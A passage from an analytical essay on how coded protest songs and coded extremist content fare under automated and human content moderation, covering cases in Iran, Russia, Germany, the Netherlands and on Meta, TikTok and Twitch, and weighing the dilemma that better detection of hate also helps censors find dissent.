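The Iranian rapper Toomaj Salehi used much less coded language and risked far more. "Soorakh Moosh" ("Mouse Hole", 2021) attacks people who defend or ignore the government's abuses, and tells them to find a hole to hide in. "Faal" ("Fortune-telling", 2022) predicts the government's fall. Salehi released his songs online under his own name and encouraged the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in police custody in September 2022. Officials could find all this in the same places his fans did. It isn't publicly known whether software also flagged any of it.

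Security forces first arrested Salehi in 2021 and arrested him again in October 2022. In 2023 a court sentenced him to more than six years in prison for "corruption on earth", a broad charge that can carry the death penalty. The Supreme Court found fault with the verdict, and he got out on bail that November. Agents arrested him again within two weeks, after he described being tortured. In April 2024 a revolutionary court in Isfahan sentenced him to death. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence in June, and Salehi left prison that December after serving a separate one-year term for propaganda against the state.

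More heavily coded lyrics might have made Salehi's songs harder to prosecute, though an Iranian revolutionary court is unlikely to demand stronger proof than the judge in St Petersburg did. They would also have made the songs less useful to protesters, who wanted to understand them at once. His case is therefore weak evidence on whether the machines' blind spots protect dissidents, though it does provide good evidence that a well-known singer can't count on them.

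### Searching old posts again

According to Scott, disguised resistance is safe largely because it leaves "few traces". Nobody recorded what English poachers said to each other, for example, but online speech usually leaves a record. A post that today's software can't decode may still exist next year, when a newer model could decode it with the help of any articles that have since explained the code.

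Platforms were searching old posts well before language models. *The Velocity of Censorship* found signs that Weibo deleted existing posts once a word became sensitive. Meta's software removed the Colombian police cartoon 16 months after a user posted it. In Leontyev's case, the police took their evidence from a video on Bumaga's Telegram channel. His lawyer pointed out that the streetlights in the video didn't match the time in the police report, but the court still sentenced the drummer to 12 days. Old posts can also remain a legal risk, because Russian courts have treated some as continuing offences for as long as they stay online.

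There is no public evidence that any government has used a language model to search old posts for coded dissent. The closest known case concerns open speech. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students for apparent support for Hamas.

Searching an archive for coded speech is in some ways easier than checking new uploads. The search doesn't have to be fast, so a security service can use a slow and expensive model. The service can also limit the search to people already under suspicion, and give the model everything they have posted or done since.

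Loseff worried about exposing living writers, so for his 1984 book he took examples only from authors who had died, emigrated, repented or already been unmasked, even when this meant leaving out better ones. That was a sensible precaution when a censor might need a scholar to explain the code. It will protect fewer writers as models get better at decoding texts without such explanations.

### The song she stopped singing

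Loginova was particularly wary of Zemfira's "Rodina" ("Homeland"), whose narrator threatens to teach someone to love the homeland and kiss its boots. She badly wanted to sing it but rarely did, and she dropped it in October 2025. She saw no danger in "Cooperative Swan Lake", which a court had banned that May. At the police station, officers told her she was there because of "Cooperative Swan Lake" and "You're a Soldier".

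Out of fear, the singer stopped performing "Rodina", which doesn't seem to have led to any charge, but she didn't foresee that the police would hold a different song against her. This is only one singer's recollection, and "Rodina" might have got her into trouble if she had kept performing it. Still, artists can't make good use of a blind spot in automated moderation if they can't tell which of their works could put them in danger.

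The South African novelist J. M. Coetzee argues in *Emerging from Censorship* that censorship can taint any writing that might come before a censor, "whether or not the censor passes it". Loseff quotes a passage from Solzhenitsyn's *The First Circle* about a writer who starts each new book determined to make no concessions. Before long he is rereading every paragraph as a powerful critic would, so it makes no difference how much the real censor would have missed.

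Fear can also lead people to use more obscure codes. Cochrane's *Thought Provokers* quotes Scott's rule that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask". If this holds online, the people in the greatest danger will often be the hardest for their own audience to understand.

### Who is safe, and for how long?

Blind spots best protect people whom officials would find only through software, typically an anonymous user with a few hundred followers on a platform too large for employees to check. A filter might catch this user's plain insult to the president but will probably miss a coded one. Nobody important is likely to complain about the coded insult either, so the user may be safe for years.

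The protection gets much weaker once a song attracts a crowd, a journalist or an informer. The singer's safety then depends on whether officials have to prove what the song means. A court that requires this proof may acquit. The courts that tried Loginova did not acquit her, and they could also punish her for the gathering. A code also doesn't conceal who is speaking. Protesters in China in 2022 held up blank sheets of paper, but their faces were still visible.

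Listeners usually run less risk than performers. Someone who shares a popular song can say they just like the tune, which is believable when millions of others share it too. Copies may also keep circulating after the singer is arrested. A blind spot in automated moderation can therefore keep a protest song available without protecting its singer.

How long the protection needs to last depends on the speaker's plans. Someone using a pun to announce tomorrow's gathering needs it to work for a day, and even a weak code may last that long. Someone about to emigrate may need a few weeks of protection, though relatives who stay behind could need longer. Someone who expects to live under the same government for decades, and whose posts stay online, needs a code that future software can't decipher either.

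## Do the same blind spots shelter hate and incitement?

Software that misses veiled jokes about a president also misses much veiled hatred. In the winter of 2024–25, researchers tested the chat filter of Twitch, a live-streaming site. It caught 22% of hateful messages overall and only 6.8% of those in two collections of implied hate. But a model that decodes more of this hatred will usually decode more veiled dissent too.

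### Deniable to outsiders, obvious to insiders

Like the Soviet authors Loseff studied, extremists who write in code want their followers to understand them without officials being able to prove what they meant. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, calls such material "implicit extremist content". According to ICCT's *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), irony lets extremists claim they were only joking and makes their ideas seem harmless to newcomers, whom recruiters can then lead towards more extreme groups.

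Many extremist symbols were innocent at first. People used runes, for example, for centuries before the Nazis adopted them. Other codes are numbers that stand for letters, or kind words used as insults. In *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection* (2023), Behrensen, a philosopher at the University of Twente, mentions German far-right circles where "golden nugget" means a refugee. Behrensen also discusses the "figleaf", a remark such as "I am not racist, but…" that gives cover to an openly racist claim. Dogwhistles like these codes get past software that has too little context, but a figleaf might fool even a model that uses context well, because the context it adds is misleading.

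A song's tune alone can carry a message. The German far right attached the slogan "Germany for the Germans, foreigners out" to "L'amour toujours", a dance hit by Gigi D'Agostino. In May 2024, news media spread a video of young people chanting it at a bar on the island of Sylt. Anyone who has seen the video may now hear the slogan in the melody, much as Kobzon's audience understood him from the opening chords, but many other people simply like the song.

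### Racist songs on TikTok

Geboers and Bösch (2025), in *Malicious earworms and useful memes*, measured how long posts with two racist songs stayed on TikTok around the German state elections of September 2024. The first song's lyrics call for killing people of Turkish descent, but the posts used only its wordless opening, as part of a popular music quiz. Leibonik's instrumental worked similarly. The second song is openly about killing immigrants, and posts with it included much of the lyrics.

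The researchers collected the posts in August and checked them again in October and December.

| Posts | Online in October | Online in December |
|---|---|---|
| First song, with a coded image | 85% | 75% |
| First song, with openly hateful text | 66% | 53% |
| Second song, all posts | 89% | 86% |
| Second song, with openly hateful text | 65% | 59% |

Posts with hateful text disappeared more often, whichever song they used. Hateful lyrics seem to have made little difference, since most posts with the second song were still up in December. TikTok's blind spot therefore seems to have included plainly worded lyrics as well as coded speech. That would help protest singers as much as racist ones.

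Nobody outside TikTok knows whether the platform or the users removed the missing posts. TikTok's published reasons for removals in the EU don't identify the posts, so researchers can't match them to the missing ones. The first two rows also cover only 65 and 38 posts. Late in 2024, TikTok said its moderation would also cover code words, symbols and audio trends that hate groups use, but no later measurement seems to show whether this worked.

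Deleting one recording of a song from TikTok doesn't remove the others. Any user can reuse the sound from someone else's post, and users upload the same song many times under different names. One version of "L'amour toujours" included a speech praising Hitler, and other users had copied that version 1,036 times.

Many people who spread such songs don't know what the songs mean. Geboers and Bösch describe a related study of motorbike posts that used another far-right song. Of the 36 accounts in its sample, only three were clearly fascist. Most of the others probably belonged to motorbike fans who had picked the sound because other bikers used it. A system that penalised everyone who used the song would mostly punish these fans.

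For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent more than 107,000 text comments from existing research collections to Twitch channels that only the team could see, with the platform's filter on its strictest setting. The results show that a large platform was using a filter that caught little hate unless it contained a slur. They don't show how much hate gets through in ordinary Twitch chat, because two of the four collections were synthetic and one of those was designed to fool hate speech detectors.

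### The case for closing the gap

The strongest argument for better detection is that a coded threat is still a threat. People who know the first TikTok song hear a call to kill Turks even without the vocals, and a Turkish user who comes across it may too. When the researchers searched for the music quiz from a new account, the ninth result was a post with that song.

Better detection can also protect free speech. Behrensen points out that trolling and threats make a platform unusable for everyone except the people responsible. A dissident who values an open platform therefore has some reason to support moderation. A filter that catches only crude hatred leaves more careful extremists on the platform, and they may be better at persuading people.

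AI has made coded propaganda easy to produce. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET) reports that neo-Nazis have used voice cloning to make English versions of Hitler's speeches, often without overt symbols. By September 2024 these versions had more than 50 million views. VOX-Pol's *Understanding How AI Fuels the Creation and Spread of Extremist Music* cites reporting that songs made with the music generator Suno circulated in Facebook groups and may have contributed to far-right violence in Britain in 2024.

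It is much less clear how much violence coded material causes. The Combating Terrorism Center's *From TikTok to Terrorism* describes "influencer preachers" as increasingly important in the radicalisation of young Europeans, but the same milieu circulates openly violent propaganda on Telegram, so it is hard to tell how much the milder videos contributed. Still, one attack can kill many people, so a platform could reasonably act on weaker evidence than it would need for rude jokes.

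### A hit song against asylum centres

In October 2025 a Dutchman who calls himself JW "Broken Veteran" released an AI-generated song whose title means "We say no, no, no to an asylum centre". It topped Spotify's global viral chart the following month (Down, 2025, *Three AI-generated songs top Spotify and Billboard charts*). ICCT finds that the song contains racist caricatures and references to the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are replacing white Europeans with immigrants.

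Spotify knew about the song and said it didn't break the rules, so a better model would not have changed the result. The distributor, DistroKid, withdrew it in November, and it isn't publicly known whether software was involved. Three weeks later, ICCT's article still described the song as being on Spotify's charts.

The song is also a protest against government policy. Opposing asylum centres is a lawful opinion, and a rule broad enough to ban the song for what it implies could cover a lot of ordinary political argument. Ad Valvas' *Students beat AI song with Sophie Straat* describes an alternative to removal. Students in Amsterdam organised people to stream a protest song by the singer Sophie Straat, which kept the other song from reaching number one in the Netherlands. This tactic works best against a well-known song and would do little against one that circulates only among extremists.

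*AI-generated parody song about immigrants storms into German Top 50* (Oltermann and Cole, 2024) describes a song that combines 1960s-style German pop with racial stereotypes about immigrants. The song had 3.5 million Spotify streams in less than a month. An exception for satire might protect it, because its supporters can call it a parody and its critics can't easily prove otherwise.

Spotify removes AI music on a huge scale. *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026) describes a campaign against junk tracks. Finding junk tracks is a different task from judging whether a popular song is hateful.

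### The kolovrat on Instagram

Neo-Nazis use the kolovrat, a type of swastika, but so do some pagans with no apparent extremist aims. The Oversight Board's *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) covers three Instagram posts that Meta referred to the Board.

The first post, from 2016, showed a woman with half her face covered, alongside the words "Slavic Army" and a kolovrat. In the caption, the writer expressed pride in being Slavic and hope that their people would "wake up". Fewer than 100 people had viewed it. The second showed a woman wearing an iron cross with a swastika and a T-shirt showing an assault rifle and the words "Defend Europe", a slogan of white supremacist groups. Its caption included the Odal rune, which the Nazis had adopted. The third advertised drawings of the same rune wrapped round a sword, with a quotation about blood and fate by the German nationalist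 writer Ernst Jünger.

Meta's policy specialists removed the first two posts and left the third up. It isn't publicly known whether software had flagged any of them first.

Meta bans the glorification of Nazism, white supremacy and similar ideologies, and its public rules say it also removes "unclear references" to them. Its internal definition of a "reference" was broader, and included positive mentions, symbols, photos without captions, unclear satire and symbols that appeared in a picture accidentally. When the user's intent is ambiguous, Meta removes the post. This is a serious problem for satirists, who often leave their intent unstated on purpose.

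Meta sorts symbols into three lists. Moderators treat the few on the first list as breaking the rules. They also remove those on the much longer second list, which includes the kolovrat, unless the context is acceptable, such as a political discussion. The short third list contains symbols with common innocent uses, including the Odal rune, and specialists normally judge these in context. Meta had not systematically audited the first or third list.

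In June 2025 the Board upheld all three of Meta's decisions. It thought the second post glorified white supremacy because several signs in it supported that reading, while the sword in the third was not enough on its own. The Board split over the first post. The majority went further than Meta, deciding that the post glorified white nationalism and that followers might read it as urging potentially violent action. A minority rejected any automatic link between Slavic pride and white nationalism, and suggested that Meta could have stopped recommending the post instead of deleting it.

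The minority has the better argument. Hardly anyone had seen the post in eight years, so the possibility that someone would read it as a call to violence is a weak reason to remove it. The second post is an easier case, because an innocent explanation would have to account for the swastika, the rifle and the slogan together.

Just Security's *Vague by Design?* accepts that the removals were defensible but finds Meta's rules contradictory. Two passages require Meta to remove unclear references, a third says it "may" remove them, and a fourth mentions only explicit support, so a user who reads all four still won't know what Meta forbids. The article's other complaint, that the Board failed to examine how extremists disguise their posts, is less convincing because a detailed public account would also teach people to evade moderation. Meta gives a similar reason for keeping its list of banned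 groups secret.

The article also says the Board "ordered" Meta to define its terms, but the Board only recommended this, and Meta accepted. According to Meta's *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025), however, the company had agreed only to assess whether it could audit its symbols, issue further guidance to reduce false positives and explain publicly how its lists work.

Other groups wanted Meta to be stricter. Cohen Montemayor (2025) argued in *Policy Advisory Opinion 2025-02-13*, a comment to the Board on behalf of CyberWell, that people use the inverted red triangle to incite violence against Jews and Israelis. But the Nazis made political prisoners wear a red triangle, and some anti-fascists still use it to honour those prisoners. Software that recognises the shape can't determine which meaning a user intends.

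Meta has used the same policy against people who opposed governments. It removed a post that encouraged people to discuss the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The Oversight Board then learned that Meta had misplaced an exception to the policy for three years, which may have led to many other wrongful removals. In 2024 the Board also overturned the removal of a post that urged Syrians to rebel against Bashar al-Assad. It is unclear whether software or a person removed the Syrian post. In both cases, Meta restored the post after the Board took an interest but before it ruled.

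### 161 and 1161

The anti-fascist code 161 has a far-right counterpart on TikTok, 1161, for "anti-anti-fascist action". A model that can decode one can decode the other.

Firoozfar and colleagues classify the methods people use to hide a message, regardless of motive. They note that the same methods let vulnerable people discuss sensitive subjects and let harmful users avoid moderation. They suggest that software could first identify how a message is hidden, and other models or human reviewers could then judge its intent, target and likely harm. Nobody has yet tested this two-step approach on their taxonomy.

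The overlap exists in other languages too. *Lost in Pronunciation* is about detecting Chinese insults disguised with similar-sounding words, the same disguise used in "river crab". *IYKYK* describes earlier work that builds lists of extremist slang from social and temporal patterns in online conversations. Presumably the same approach could list the words exiled Russians use about Putin.

A system can decode a message correctly and still misclassify the speaker. In the TikTok data, an anti-fascist account with 21,900 followers used a fascist song to target fascists. A system that classified accounts by their choice of song would label this one fascist.

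ICCT lists five kinds of warning sign for human reviewers: concealed meaning, links to extremist groups, misleading uses of history, hints that people should act, and a presumed intent to cause harm. A dissident song could easily contain concealed meaning and hints that people should act, and a hostile official would claim to see the other three. One of ICCT's examples is false history that denies a state's territorial legitimacy, a description Beijing could apply to much writing about Taiwan.

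### What might tell them apart?

The most useful evidence is whom the speech targets. The racist TikTok songs call for violence against people because of their origin, while "Cooperative Swan Lake" attacks a ruler and his supporters. A written rule can include this difference, and a language model can often apply it. But Behrensen cites research on Kenya, where political loyalties follow ethnic lines so closely that an attack on a party may also be an attack on an ethnic group.

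A post's likely harm also matters, since a dissident can incite violence and a racist's joke may be too feeble to do much damage. That harm can depend on events outside the post, as the Oversight Board's comparison of Khamenei with Salman Rushdie showed, and a moderation model would need information about those events in its prompt or training data.

A speaker's other posts can help distinguish a biker from a neo-Nazi, or a satirist from a sincere bigot. But a system that collects this information also builds a file on every user it examines. A platform can reduce the danger by looking only at recent public posts and deleting its notes after the decision, though users would have to trust it to do so.

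Narrow rules limit the damage when software or reviewers misunderstand someone. The UN Human Rights Committee says governments should generally allow symbols and restrict them when they are "directly and predominantly associated with incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". A ban on unclear references would allow far more removals. Narrow rules will also let some coded hatred through, including some that its targets clearly understand.

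ICCT wants trained people to make the difficult decisions, with more than one reviewer checking each case. It is right that context matters, but part of its evidence against AI is weak, because the 95% failure rate it cites is for companies' AI projects in general. People also made many of the mistakes in the Oversight Board's cases. Review is most useful when the reviewer is independent of whoever wanted the post removed and decides while the post still matters.

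### The same model under another government

A hostile government could keep the model and discard these protections. If the model applies a written rule, an official could replace "ethnic minorities" in it with "the army" or "the leadership" in a few minutes. The official could also leave the rule against extremism unchanged and add opponents to the list of extremists, as Russian courts did with Navalny's organisations.

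The model could then sort new posts, search old ones, or explain a hidden meaning to a police officer who had missed it. Its explanation might also end up in a court file. A language model could write several pages linking almost any song to Putin, and the court that banned "Cooperative Swan Lake" could have used such pages to justify its decision.

A government can also ask platforms to apply their rules more widely, without running any software of its own. The broader the rule against "references", the more easily officials can describe their critics as extremists in a complaint. This risk exists in democracies too, as London's police showed in the drill case.

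### Behrensen's dilemma

Behrensen argues that better hate speech detection creates a genuine moral dilemma. Large platforms can't do without automated moderation, and current software is biased and misses context, so there are good reasons to improve it. But if engineers succeeded, even with well-paid annotators from many countries and proper privacy protection, rulers who call criticism terrorism or "defamation of the military" would have a more accurate tool for finding it. A platform's owner could also use it against critics. Behrensen therefore thinks there are also good reasons to resist the improvement and accept the present flaws, to preserve "resistant pockets of speech".

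The filters' present flaws also silence people worth protecting. Twitch's filter missed most implied hatred, yet Shukla and colleagues found that it blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people. When they added slurs to hateful messages that had got through, the filter caught all of them, because it was reacting to vocabulary. A model that accounted for what messages meant could make fewer mistakes of both kinds. In a separate 2025 study, Hartmann and colleagues found similar problems in most of the commercial moderation tools they tested, which missed implied hatred while flagging too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs.

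This reply works for a platform that wants to leave satire up. Better understanding would have helped Meta see that the "two buttons" meme mocked the Turkish government, but a censor who understood such a joke would delete it because it mocked the government.

The case for accepting the flaws has also weakened since 2023, when it was more plausible that holding back hate speech research would keep useful tools from censors. General-purpose language models can now interpret a lot of wordplay, and Yu and colleagues have already built a filter around China's political categories. If a platform refuses to improve its detection of hate, its users suffer, while a large government loses very little.

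Holding back specialised material makes more sense, especially lists of codes and labelled examples in languages with little other data. *IYKYK* offers its models and datasets only to verified researchers, and Firoozfar and colleagues kept the most sensitive decodings vague. China can hire graduates to compile its own lists, so these precautions are more likely to slow a government with a small budget and few people who know the slang.
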